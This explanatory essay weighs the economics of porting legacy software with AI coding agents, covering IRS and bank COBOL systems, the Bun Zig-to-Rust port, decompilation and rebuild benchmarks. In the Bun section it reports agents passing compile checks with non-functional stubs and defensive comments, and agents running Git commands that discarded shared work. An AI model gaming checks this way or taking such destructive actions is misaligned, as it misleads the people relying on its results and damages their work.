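# AI coding agents and legacy software: the cost of porting and reverse engineering, and the effect on programmers' jobs

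## What is porting old software, and why has it cost so much?

Porting means moving a program to another programming language or another kind of machine while keeping its behaviour. Most of the demand for it comes from legacy software, which means programs still in use whose language, platform or authors have become hard to replace. Banks and governments have a lot of legacy software. Much of theirs is written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and runs on mainframes, which are large central computers built for high volumes of transactions. Even a forty-year-old program is not legacy if its owner can still hire people to change it and buy machines to run it.

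For decades, many owners of old software put off porting it because the work was expensive and often went badly. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, have made some of that work far cheaper. In 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used them to port Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript. Whether this changes an owner's decision depends on which costs have fallen, since writing code is only one of them.

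### One small program

A bank might have a 400-line COBOL program from 1986 that calculates the interest on savings accounts each night. It reads a file of balances, multiplies each by the daily rate, drops all digits after the fourth decimal place and writes a new file. One line adds a quarter of a percentage point for accounts whose numbers begin with 77, and nobody at the bank remembers why.

The bank could port the program by translating it into Java, a newer language, so that every account earns the same interest to the last digit. The port would keep the 77 rule whether or not anyone understood it. The bank's programmers could instead reimplement the program, writing a new one from the bank's published terms and the figures the old one produces, without using the old code. The new program may well be cleaner, but it will include the 77 rule only if somebody spots the rule in the figures.

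Reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, from its code, its compiled file (the version the machine runs) or its behaviour. The findings can then guide a port or a reimplementation. Here, reverse engineering would uncover the 77 rule but probably not the reason for it, which might be a promise to the customers of a rival the bank took over in 1991.

The bank could also keep its program in COBOL and move it to new hardware, which is called rehosting. *What is COBOL modernization?*, a guide from the mainframe maker IBM (Caballar and Stryker, 2025), says this usually requires some changes, and that programmers may have to recompile the code or change how it accesses data. Rehosting replaces the ageing machine, but the bank still has a program that few people can change.

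### Agents, tokens and tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. To port the interest program, an agent would open the COBOL file, write a Java version, compile it, read the error messages, correct the code and run it on sample accounts. It would repeat these steps until the outputs matched or a person stopped it.

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge for both input and output, usually at a higher rate for output. The agent's loop raises the bill because much of the same text goes in again at every step. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps, with 20,000 tokens of code and notes going in each time and 20,000 tokens coming out over the whole job. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million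 output tokens, the port costs $4.50, or less if the seller discounts repeated text. *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), a Reuters story published by Firstpost, reported that experienced COBOL programmers could earn more than $100 an hour, a rate at which $4.50 pays for less than three minutes of work.

The $4.50 translation might be wrong. One safeguard is a test suite, a set of automatic checks that a program must pass. A check might require that $1,000 at 3.65% a year earn exactly ten cents in a day. Somebody has to think of each check and supply the right answer, and nobody will have thought of the 77 accounts, so the suite won't cover them. Comparison testing avoids this problem by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Running both on last night's two million real accounts would immediately expose a missing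 77 rule. But this method treats the old program's mistakes as right answers, and it doesn't check anything absent from last night's data, such as a leap day.

### Where the money goes

The cost of a port has five parts: understanding the old program, translating it, testing the result, switching live work to the new system (the cutover), and delaying other work. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), incurred all five in full in a port it began in April 2016, years before coding agents existed. It set out to move two programs from assembly language, which spells out a machine's instructions one by one, to Java. They are the most complex programs in the Individual Master File, the 1960s system that holds individual taxpayers' accounts. The code was not enormous, at about 200,000 lines according to Federal News Network.

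Understanding such a system is slow because so little of it is documented. In the Reuters story, COBOL veterans say that the original programmers rarely wrote handbooks, and that knowing the language is not enough because the systems differ so much from one another. The undocumented knowledge is held by the people who work on the systems, and it can be lost when they leave. Government Executive's *Job cuts could throw a wrench in the IRS’s plan to modernize* (2025) cites an employee who said during the IRS's 2025 staff cuts that repairs were taking days because nobody who knew the systems was left.

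Translating the code may have been the easier part of the job. In 2018, Federal News Network described a method for converting the assembly code to Java, which the former IRS manager Jian Wang had developed and the IRS went on to patent. In 2024, the new programs were still in testing.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, described the testing in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024). The IRS ran large volumes of data through both versions and compared the results. A mismatch could mean a fault in the Java, an oddity in the old system's logic or data, or a difference the IRS could accept after checking that it didn't harm other systems. Someone had to decide which it was in each case. The new programs also had to finish within three hours, and in October 2023 they were taking 4.6. The team fixed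 that by running the programs on four mainframe partitions instead of two.

To prepare for the cutover, the IRS planned to run the old and new systems side by side for eight months of 2024, starting only after 38 processing cycles had run without a defect. By September 2023 the team could see it would miss that target, but the chief information officer let the parallel run go ahead while repairs continued. TIGTA reports that this worried the project's managers, because the new engine would be in live use during its first peak filing season and the IRS would have to keep the old system ready in case it needed to switch back. The Reuters story reports a similar fear among bank executives, who describe a nightmare in which a switch fails and the account data of millions of customers vanishes.

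The IRS postponed the January 2025 switch to the new engine until after the filing season, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The IRS estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, or nearly $12 million a month. In June 2025, two employees expected the new engine to go live the following month, nine years after the project began.

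The fifth cost is delay to other work, which budgets seldom include. While a port is under way, any change to the old program has to be made in the new one too, or postponed. Other projects also have to wait for the port. At the IRS, for example, a new system for managing taxpayers' accounts depended on stable code from the port.

The port was part of a larger project to replace the Individual Master File. The IRS had spent $2 billion on that project by September 2024, according to *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Work started in 2009. One milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, and in 2024 the IRS was aiming to finish in fiscal year 2028. In March 2025 it paused its modernization programs to evaluate AI technology, according to The Star's *US IRS pauses modernization investments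 to evaluate AI technology* (2025).

### The owner's decision

An owner should port when the expected saving in upkeep and risk exceeds the sum of the five costs:

upkeep saved + expected losses avoided > understanding + translation + testing + cutover + delay

Upkeep is the yearly cost of running and maintaining the system, totaled over the new system's life and discounted because money saved in ten years is worth less than money spent now. Expected losses are the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage it would do.

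The IRS's other great ledger, the Business Master File, costs $332 million a year to run, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. The IRS first estimated that modernizing it would cost $549 million, and an independent assessment in April 2024 said $1.25 billion. Both estimates include improvements that a pure port would leave out. If the new system cost a quarter less to run, which is a guess, it would save $83 million a year and pay for itself in under seven years at the lower estimate, or about fifteen at the higher. But at a 7% discount rate, saving $83 million a year forever is worth about $1.19 billion today, so at the higher estimate the savings in running costs would never cover the price. The case for modernizing would then have to rest on reducing the risk of a rare disaster, which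 is very hard to put a figure on.

Understandably, many owners waited. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells modernization work, concedes in *The changing economics of enterprise software* that companies kept deferring projects to consolidate their systems because untangling them cost more upfront than running them did, and calls such choices pragmatic. Owners also had cheaper partial solutions, such as one Caballar and Stryker describe, which is to wrap an old program in a modern interface so that newer software can use it without anyone changing the COBOL.

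Programmers also had reasons to be cautious about rewriting old code, and Joel Spolsky gave the best-known account of them in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), which attacked the browser company Netscape for rewriting its product from scratch. Spolsky argued that much of what looks like a mess in old code is bug fixes, and that programmers want to start again because code is harder to read than to write. A function that only has to display a window may have grown to two pages because it also handles problems such as low memory or a user removing the floppy disk partway through. A fix may be only two characters long, yet the bug may have taken weeks of real use to find. A rewrite discards these fixes and gives competitors two or three years during which the company cannot respond to the market. Netscape went almost three years between major releases while its market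 share collapsed. Microsoft also failed in an attempt to rewrite Word, but it had kept working on the old version, so it still had a product to sell.

These are selected examples, and Netscape was also competing with a free browser from Microsoft, so the rewrite was not solely to blame. Spolsky's argument about losing old knowledge applies mainly to reimplementation, because a faithful port keeps the floppy-disk fix, just as it keeps the 77 rule. His argument about lost years applies to both porting and reimplementation. In *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"* (2007), Rob Landley found the advice mostly good and pointed to the Linux kernel developers, who turn old code into new a step at a time, much as Spolsky recommended.

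Commonwealth Bank of Australia did go ahead. In April 2008 it announced that it would replace core systems that had supported it for over 45 years, at a forecast cost of about A$580 million over four years (Commonwealth Bank, 2008). It had already spent two years on research. The bank chose a ready-made package from the software company SAP over a port, so translating old code cannot have been the main expense. In 2009 it added A$150 million to bring in two subsidiaries, which took the budget to about A$730 million. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that the budget then rose by about half, to A$1.1 billion, and the schedule by a year. According to the Reuters story, the project took five years and cost more than A$1 billion.

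This was one of the successes, because the bank did get its new system, in 2012. It moved from that SAP core to a newer one in October 2025, according to iTnews' *How CBA unlocked 90 percent of its customer and transaction data*. The bank had about thirteen years to recover the A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$85 million a year before discounting.

Savings can also fall short of expectations. A US government fund for upgrading federal systems had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Agencies expected 24 of the projects to save a total of $1.06 billion. Those projects had saved $13.5 million so far, though nearly all the savings were due in fiscal year 2027 or later. Of the six completed projects that were expected to save money, four saved less than planned, in some cases because moving the systems cost more than planned.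 Agencies never expected savings from another 37 projects, which they justified on grounds such as security and better service. Many of the 68 projects were not ports, but agencies had to weigh their cost against the expected benefits in the same way.

### How much old software is waiting

The amount of old software in use is usually given in lines of COBOL, but the estimates are uncertain. Caballar and Stryker give 250 billion lines. Fortune (2023) quotes an estimate of 220 billion to 800 billion from OpenText, an IT company, a range so wide that it probably doesn't come from a count. Organisations' figures for their own code are much smaller. Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* cites 343 million lines at the Bank of New York Mellon in 2012 and roughly 60 million at the US Social Security Administration in 2014. It would take more than 700 organisations with as much COBOL as that bank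 to reach 250 billion lines. That may be possible worldwide, but the totals are only industry estimates.

Official figures are narrower but more reliable. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), the US government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that they spend about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, many of which are not legacy systems. GAO asked 24 agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernize, received 69, and picked the 11 in the worst state. These are between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight use outdated languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. Only three have complete replacement plans.

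GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten in 2019. By February 2025 agencies had finished three of them, and one of the other seven had no completion date. According to GAO's *A Look at the Federal Government's Aging Computer Systems* (2019), agencies also named at least 94 legacy systems that they had modernized successfully in the five years before that first list, some by converting the code. Those 94 are successes that the agencies chose to report, and they probably include many easier jobs, whereas GAO's lists pick out the worst cases.

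## How do agents port a large program from its source code?

The best-documented example is the port of Bun by its creator, Jarred Sumner. In May 2026 he used coding agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days.

The fullest account is Sumner's own, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He discloses that the AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that much of the port used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sells access to that model, so it gains if the port looks good. But Bun's code and its history of changes are public, and outsiders have checked parts of his account.

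Bun was five years old and its author still ran the project, so porting it was much easier than porting legacy software at a bank or the IRS would be.

### Why Bun's memory bugs prompted a port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it.

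A running program takes memory from the computer and should release each piece exactly once. If it never releases a piece, it leaks memory and may eventually run out. If it releases a piece too early or twice, it can crash or corrupt its data. JavaScript avoids most of this with a garbage collector, a routine that finds unused memory and reclaims it. In Zig, the programmer has to write the cleanup everywhere it is needed. Bun uses both approaches, and Sumner blames that mixture for many of its crashes and leaks. In one case, every call to Bun's build function leaked about 3 MB, so a process that ran 2,000 builds ended up using 6.7 GB.

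Rust automates much of this work. Its compiler rejects most code that could use memory after freeing it, and adds the cleanup code. Programmers can turn off some of these checks inside blocks marked "unsafe". Bun needs some of these blocks because about a fifth of its code is C++ and it relies on several C and C++ libraries that Rust cannot check.

Sumner originally planned to stay with Zig and enforce stricter rules for handling memory. He had ruled out a port because he expected it to take a small team a full year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. Then he tried the new model for a week, without expecting it to work.

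Sumner decided to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new halves. This is the opposite of the step-at-a-time approach that Landley admired in the Linux kernel. Sumner also put off tidying the Rust. He wanted it to look as much like the Zig as possible at first, even where a Rust programmer would have written it differently, so that the team would recognise its own code and reviewers could compare the two versions side by side.

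### A guide, a table and three files

Before the porting began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the model wrote up the results as a porting guide. Gergely, who quotes some of its rules in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says the guide is 600 lines long. One rule bans Rust's standard modules for files and networks, because Bun handles those itself. Another lets an agent rearrange a few lines to satisfy the compiler if it leaves a note for whoever compares the versions later. According to the guide's opening, reposted in *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026), agents should write a faithful draft of each file, which doesn't have to compile until a later phase.

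Rust often requires the programmer to state how long each piece of memory has to last, known as its lifetime. Zig code doesn't record this, and the guide could not supply it. Sumner therefore had agents work it out through small-scale reverse engineering. They read every field of every data structure, traced how the code used it and proposed a lifetime. Two more agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table for later agents to consult.

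Sumner then tried the method on 3 of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth made the corrections. He used much the same arrangement for the rest of the port, in about 50 automated loops that handed out tasks and collected the results.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner thinks an agent judging its own code tends to accept it, as a person would. One bug the reviewers caught involved closing a pipe, a channel between two programs. The new code asked a library to close the pipe, which the library does a moment later, but Rust's automatic cleanup freed the pipe's memory at once. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled, although it contained the kind of bug that the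 port was meant to remove.

### Sixty-four agents at once

When Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448 files, the run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one folder and used Git, a program that tracks changes to code. One agent ran a Git command that set aside everyone's unsaved work, another ran the command that restores such work, and then one ran a command that discards it. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk.

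Sumner had the instructions changed so that agents could use Git only to save specific files, and could not run the compiler or any other slow command. The run then worked, but slowly, so he split it across four copies of the project with 16 agents in each. The 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Gergely estimates that they needed about two days to draft the whole program, none of which worked yet.

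The Zig version had compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, to make it compile faster. Crates cannot depend on one another in a circle, and parts of Bun did, so agents first had to work out where that code belonged and move it. After that, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

One person could spend months on such a list, but it suited the agents because each error came with a file, a line and a reason, and running the compiler again could confirm a fix. For each crate, the loop ran the compiler once, grouped the errors by file and divided them among the agents. The agents fixed the errors, reviewed the fixes and made corrections. They didn't recompile partway through, to avoid getting in each other's way. Gergely says they worked from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, partly while the team slept.

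This stage also had a false start. Sumner had asked the agents to get every crate to compile, and some did so by replacing difficult functions with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do what the functions should. Agents also began adding long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

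In both cases he corrected the instructions and left the code to the agents. They were going to write a million lines, so repairing them one at a time would have made little sense.

At least one placeholder stayed in the ported code anyway. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks, and the Zig version had room for 2,048 names in each extra block. In the port, an agent temporarily set this to 64, and nobody replaced it. The maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects reached the new limit.

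### Passing the tests on six platforms

The first version that compiled crashed on startup. Agents got Bun's commands running one by one, then worked through the test suite about 100 files at a time. Some tests launch 10,000 processes or use up every network connection on the machine. Sumner set limits on memory and processing power, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

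The tests then moved to Bun's test servers, which cover macOS, Linux and Windows on two kinds of processor each. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Linux passed every test a day and a half later, and on 14 May all six platforms passed together. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port into Bun's main code, but he did not yet think it was ready for a stable release.

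### The bill

Before it was merged, the port used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of input that the model had already processed and could reread at a discount, and 690 million tokens of output. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. He doesn't break it down, but prices of $10 per million tokens for new input, $50 for output and $1 for rereading would give $165,500, with rereading the largest item at $72,000. The output averages almost 1,300 tokens per line of the original, far more than a line of Rust contains, so most of it must have been reasoning, reviews and repeated attempts.

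Sumner estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it thoroughly about a year. At an assumed $250,000 a year to employ each engineer, that would have cost $750,000, about four and a half times the $165,000 AI bill. The estimate is one person's judgement, and nobody will ever test it. Sumner also says that the team would never have done the port by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing memory bugs. The AI bill was therefore extra spending on a job that had become cheap enough to do, and it did not save Bun three engineers' pay.

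Anthropic didn't pay list prices. Its employees get their tokens free, as Simon Willison (2026) points out in a post also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, and Gergely notes that list prices include the company's margin. Another firm would have to pay the full amount or use cheaper models for some of the work.

The figure also leaves out Sumner's time, the test servers and everything after the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, checked the project's public records in late July and found that agents and Anthropic employees were still working on the Rust code. Bun's bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 less than three weeks before. Lockwood suggests the total could be approaching $800,000 if the work was still costing $10,000 a day. That daily figure is a guess, and much of the summer's work went into new features and ordinary bugs. Still, the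 $165,000 clearly covers getting the port to pass its tests but not the further cost of getting it to users.

### A check that disappeared

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one), and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The clearest example involves an assertion, a line that checks whether something the programmer believes is actually true. Programmers usually compile a debug build for themselves, with extra checks, and a faster release build for users. Simplified, the two versions of the line were:

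    Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
    Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)

The line adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer is editing it, and checks that the file landed in the expected position. In Zig, "assert" is an ordinary function, so the program runs the code inside the brackets before calling it, and the file is added to the list in every build.

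Rust's "debug_assert!" is a macro, an instruction to the compiler to generate code. In a release build it generates nothing, so everything inside the brackets disappears, including the step that adds the file. The debug build therefore worked, but in the release build page refreshing broke for some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages. The safe way in Rust is to add the file on one line and check its position on the next.

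The port's literal style made it easy to check, but it also made these two lines look almost identical, so a reviewer had to know that the two languages treat assertions differently to notice the bug. A rule about assertions in the porting guide would probably have prevented it, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem.

### Did the port fix the memory problems?

Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version of Bun that were gone in the Rust version. One was a memory leak in the build function, and 2,000 builds now used 609 MB. The Rust version also ran 2% to 5% faster in his benchmarks.

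Some outside evidence comes from Prisma, which hosts customers' programs on Bun and describes a test that read the same stored file repeatedly. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system killed it, while the Rust version never went above about 118 MB in 4,096 rounds. Prisma's database connections had also been getting stuck whenever it paused and resumed a machine, and on the Rust version they recovered. Prisma was confident enough to launch its service on a preview of the Rust version, though it said the unsafe code and the translation still needed review. These tests compare two builds of Bun, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from Rust and how much from other repairs.

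Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Sumner gives Rust too much credit. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) says that Zig has long supported the optimization behind the speed gain, and that much of the reduction in Bun's file size came from work the team could have done in Zig. Sumner attributes only the first few megabytes of that reduction to the port, which partly supports Kelley's point. Kelley also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile, which Sumner doesn't say.

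Rust's guarantees are also weaker inside the unsafe blocks. Sumner puts their share at about 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines, though those counts work out to nearer 3.5%. Most of the blocks are one line long. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 of them and concluded that most could be removed. The much smaller research port in *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) suggests that this is hard, since it eliminated every unsafe function declaration but only 57% of the risky patterns inside functions.

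The share of code marked unsafe is a useful measure only if the rest is safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a report from May about a function in the port that was not marked unsafe but could leave the program pointing at memory it had already freed. The proposed fix was to mark the function unsafe, which would at least warn programmers who use it.

A poster in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum thread about Kelley's essay, argues that Bun's rewrite was unfinished because it produced a literal translation that the team would have to spend more to clean up, whereas a traditional rewrite would have ended with normal Rust code. I expect some of that cleanup to be optional, but the poster is right that the two products are different.

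### What happened after the merge

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy in July, so the port was running on users' machines.

Other users waited longer. Sumner had wanted to avoid a long freeze, but the first stable Rust release, version 1.4, came on 20 August, 100 days after the last stable Zig release on 12 May. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, says this was the longest gap between Bun releases since 2022. He lists a series of missed release dates that began with 7 July, and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. People who wanted the new version sooner could install a preview.

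The port was only one cause of the wait. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features and more than 2,900 fixes since version 1.3. That total includes work from before the port, so it is weak evidence about the effects of moving to Rust.

More regressions turned up after the new version was released to everyone. Bun's notes for the next release, 1.4.1, list at least 14 faults that first appeared in 1.4.0. For example, Bun gave up on some network requests too early, and on macOS some addresses on private networks stopped working. It isn't clear from the notes which faults came from the port and which from the new features.

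Kelley had predicted trouble of this kind. He argues that because the test suite missed so many bugs in the Zig version, it can't be trusted to catch mistakes in a million lines that nobody had reviewed. "Nobody" is a little unfair, because Sumner read a lot of the code and agents reviewed all of it, but no person had read the whole port. Kelley is right about the tests, because Bun's old memory bugs were often in places the tests rarely reached, such as the handling of an error at an awkward moment. The tests would miss a translation mistake there too, so in those places the port depended on Rust's compiler and on the agents having copied the Zig faithfully.

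Despite the regressions, the hosting company Trigger.dev moved its own code from a rival runtime to Bun 1.4.4 at the end of October, as *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes. Even Kelley, who hadn't believed the technology was ready for such a port, concedes that Sumner succeeded.

### Why it worked for Bun

Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, including a part that he ported by hand from another language. He therefore knew which Zig patterns would cause trouble and could tell when the agents were going wrong. Gergely doubts that the method would work without a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

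The test suite mattered at least as much. It makes almost 1.4 million checks on Linux and just over a million on Windows. The tests are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and use Bun as any other program would, so they ran on the Rust version without translation. If they had been written in Zig, the agents would have had to port them too, and a mistake in a ported test could have hidden the same mistake in the program. The agents also had a clear target, because no test could be skipped or deleted.

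Switching over was also easy, because each user could choose when to install the Rust version and could go back to the Zig version if something broke. A bank can't give its customers the same choice between an old ledger and a new one.

The same agents could probably translate the bank's 1986 interest program in minutes. But the bank has neither the program's author nor a test for the 77 rule, so it would have to rely on comparison testing before it could trust the result.

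## Can agents rebuild a program without its source code?

Bun's agents could read the source code of the program they were porting, but some owners don't have the source code for their programs. A company may have lost it, or may have bought the program from a supplier that kept the code and later closed. An agent can then try to turn the compiled file back into readable code, or it can run the program, watch what it does and reimplement it. In 2026 agents could do much of both, but their success depended heavily on how they could check their work.

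### From machine code back to readable code

A compiler keeps only what the processor needs, so it discards comments and usually the names of variables and functions. Types, which programmers use to distinguish a balance from a date, become sizes and positions in memory. The compiler may also copy a short function into the functions that call it, or rearrange a loop to make it faster.

A decompiler reverses part of this. Ghidra, a free one from the US National Security Agency, works out where each function begins and ends, follows the jumps between instructions to reconstruct loops and conditions, and prints the result in something like the language C. A line that adds interest to a bank account might come back like this:

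    Original:    account->balance += interest;
    Decompiled:  *(int *)(param_1 + 8) = *(int *)(param_1 + 8) + param_2;

The second line is correct. It adds a number to the one stored eight bytes into a block of memory. But a reader has to work out that the block is an account and the stored number is its balance, and a real program has thousands of such lines.

Language models are good at this kind of guess because they were trained on so much code that does similar things. A model can name the function, describe the block of memory as an account, and replace every later mention of "eight bytes in" with "balance". But if it mislabels a fee as interest, the next programmer may be worse off than with "param_2", because the wrong name is misleading.

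Fans who decompile old console games check their code unusually strictly. They write C for one function, compile it with the compiler and settings that the studio used in the 1990s, and compare the result with the bytes in the game. If every byte matches, the function does exactly what the original did on every possible input, which no test suite could establish. A match can't confirm that the names in the C code are the original ones, because the compiler discards names.

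Matching by hand is slow. The compiler's choices depend on details such as the order in which the programmer declared the variables, so a function can be logically right and still compile to code that differs from the original by a few instructions. Volunteers took almost two years to match *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a Nintendo 64 game, and finished in November 2021.

The work suits an agent because each attempt can be checked immediately and exactly. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (2025), the programmer Chris Lewis describes decompiling another Nintendo 64 game, *Snowboard Kids 2*. A script picked the function that looked easiest, Anthropic's Claude worked on it unattended, and the script moved on when the compiled bytes matched the original or Claude gave up. Lewis got further in three weeks this way than in the previous three months.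 This comparison measures one hobbyist's calendar time, and the pace was unlikely to last because the easy functions went first. Lewis's follow-up, *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (2026), is named for the difficult functions left at the end.

Few businesses could use the byte test, because they would need the original compiler and its exact settings. A looser test is whether the recovered code compiles and passes tests. By that measure, Tan and colleagues reported in *LLM4Decompile* (2024) that models trained for decompilation succeeded more than twice as often as Ghidra or the general-purpose model GPT-4o. However, they tested single functions rather than the whole programs a business would need to recover.

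### Rebuilding from behaviour

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether an agent can rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) uses 200 open-source command-line programs. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median has 8,635, and the largest are well-known systems such as the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets the compiled program and its documentation. It can run the program but not read its file, so it can't use a decompiler, and it has no internet access. It can write the replacement in any language.

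A hidden test suite then compares the new program's output with the original's. To build these suites, Yang and colleagues had another agent explore each original program, with access to its source code, and record the program's behavior. The median suite has 770 tests, and a task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

None of the nine models in the May paper solved any of the tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A week later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed a newer model, GPT-5.5, in first place. It had solved one task (0.5% of the total) and come close on another 13.5%.

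Results on the second benchmark, *MirrorCode*, were very different. The research group Epoch AI built it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It has 25 programs, including interpreters, compression tools and cryptography software, and again the agent can run the original program but not read its source code. When the benchmark came out in June, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores on both benchmarks probably understate what agents can do now.

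The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for Bun's engineers, that would cost roughly $10,000 to $80,000, though no engineer has done the work to test this estimate. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates, but the benchmark doesn't count a program as solved unless it passes every test.

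That rule may explain a disagreement about the largest programs. The Decoder reports that every model failed on all the large ones, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both could be true if pkl, like gotree, fell just short of a perfect score. Overall, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run from some model, and four more had a run above 99%. The agents did worst on ruff, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes.

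### Why the scores are so far apart

Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one benchmark and 56% on the other, even though both hide the source code and both demand perfection. The programs in MirrorCode aren't obviously easier, since gotree is nearly twice the size of the median program in ProgramBench. What the agents could see and spend differed much more:

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | can run it, can't read it | can run it, can't read it |
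| Documentation | yes | yes |
| Tests the agent can see | none | about two thirds, with a tool that scores its work |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours or 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit |
| Programming language | agent's choice | assigned |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tasks solved | 0% | 56% |

The visible tests probably matter most, because an agent working on MirrorCode can score its program at any time, see which tests fail and keep working, much as Bun's agents did. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that an agent can't pass just by storing the right answers.

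On ProgramBench, agents get no indication that they have work left. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task, about a sixty-sixth of the cost of gotree. Across all nine models, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs, rather than being stopped by the limits. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one go and finished after 17 commands.

These agents could have made their own tests by comparing the original program's output with theirs. Yang and colleagues found that four representative models spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running the original. But the agents didn't search widely enough to find everything the hidden tests covered. Nobody seems to have run the same programs with and without visible tests, so it isn't certain how much of the gap visible tests explain.

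Some of the gap may also come from unfair tests. An agent that reads the source code can write tests for things an outsider would never think to try. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test of a command missing from the documentation. But the tests for seqtk, which processes genetic sequences, appear to use two commands that the agent's documentation leaves out. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task remake by Vetto, a company that builds such tests, also reports problems with duplicated tests and fairness in the original. Vetto is promoting its own version, but the seqtk example suggests the complaint has some basis.

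Requiring a perfect score is also a harsh standard. If a program had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only about 2% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true odds would be better. Still, an agent can score near zero even when much of the software it writes works. The Decoder notes that failed attempts at MirrorCode usually pass at least 90% of the tests.

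For a bank, 90% would be far too low. An agent that could only run the 1986 interest program would discover the 77 rule if it tried an account number beginning with 77, which would take about a hundred random tries. It would almost certainly miss a rule for a single customer or for one day in 1999. Someone with the source code can see that such a rule exists without knowing what triggers it in practice, and no amount of running the program can fully replace reading the code.

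The new programs are also shorter than the originals and have fewer files. Among attempts that passed at least three quarters of the tests, Yang and colleagues found a median of 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Some of this difference is presumably due to missing features. The tests don't measure speed or memory use, so a program could pass them all and still be too slow to use.

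### A C compiler and a web framework

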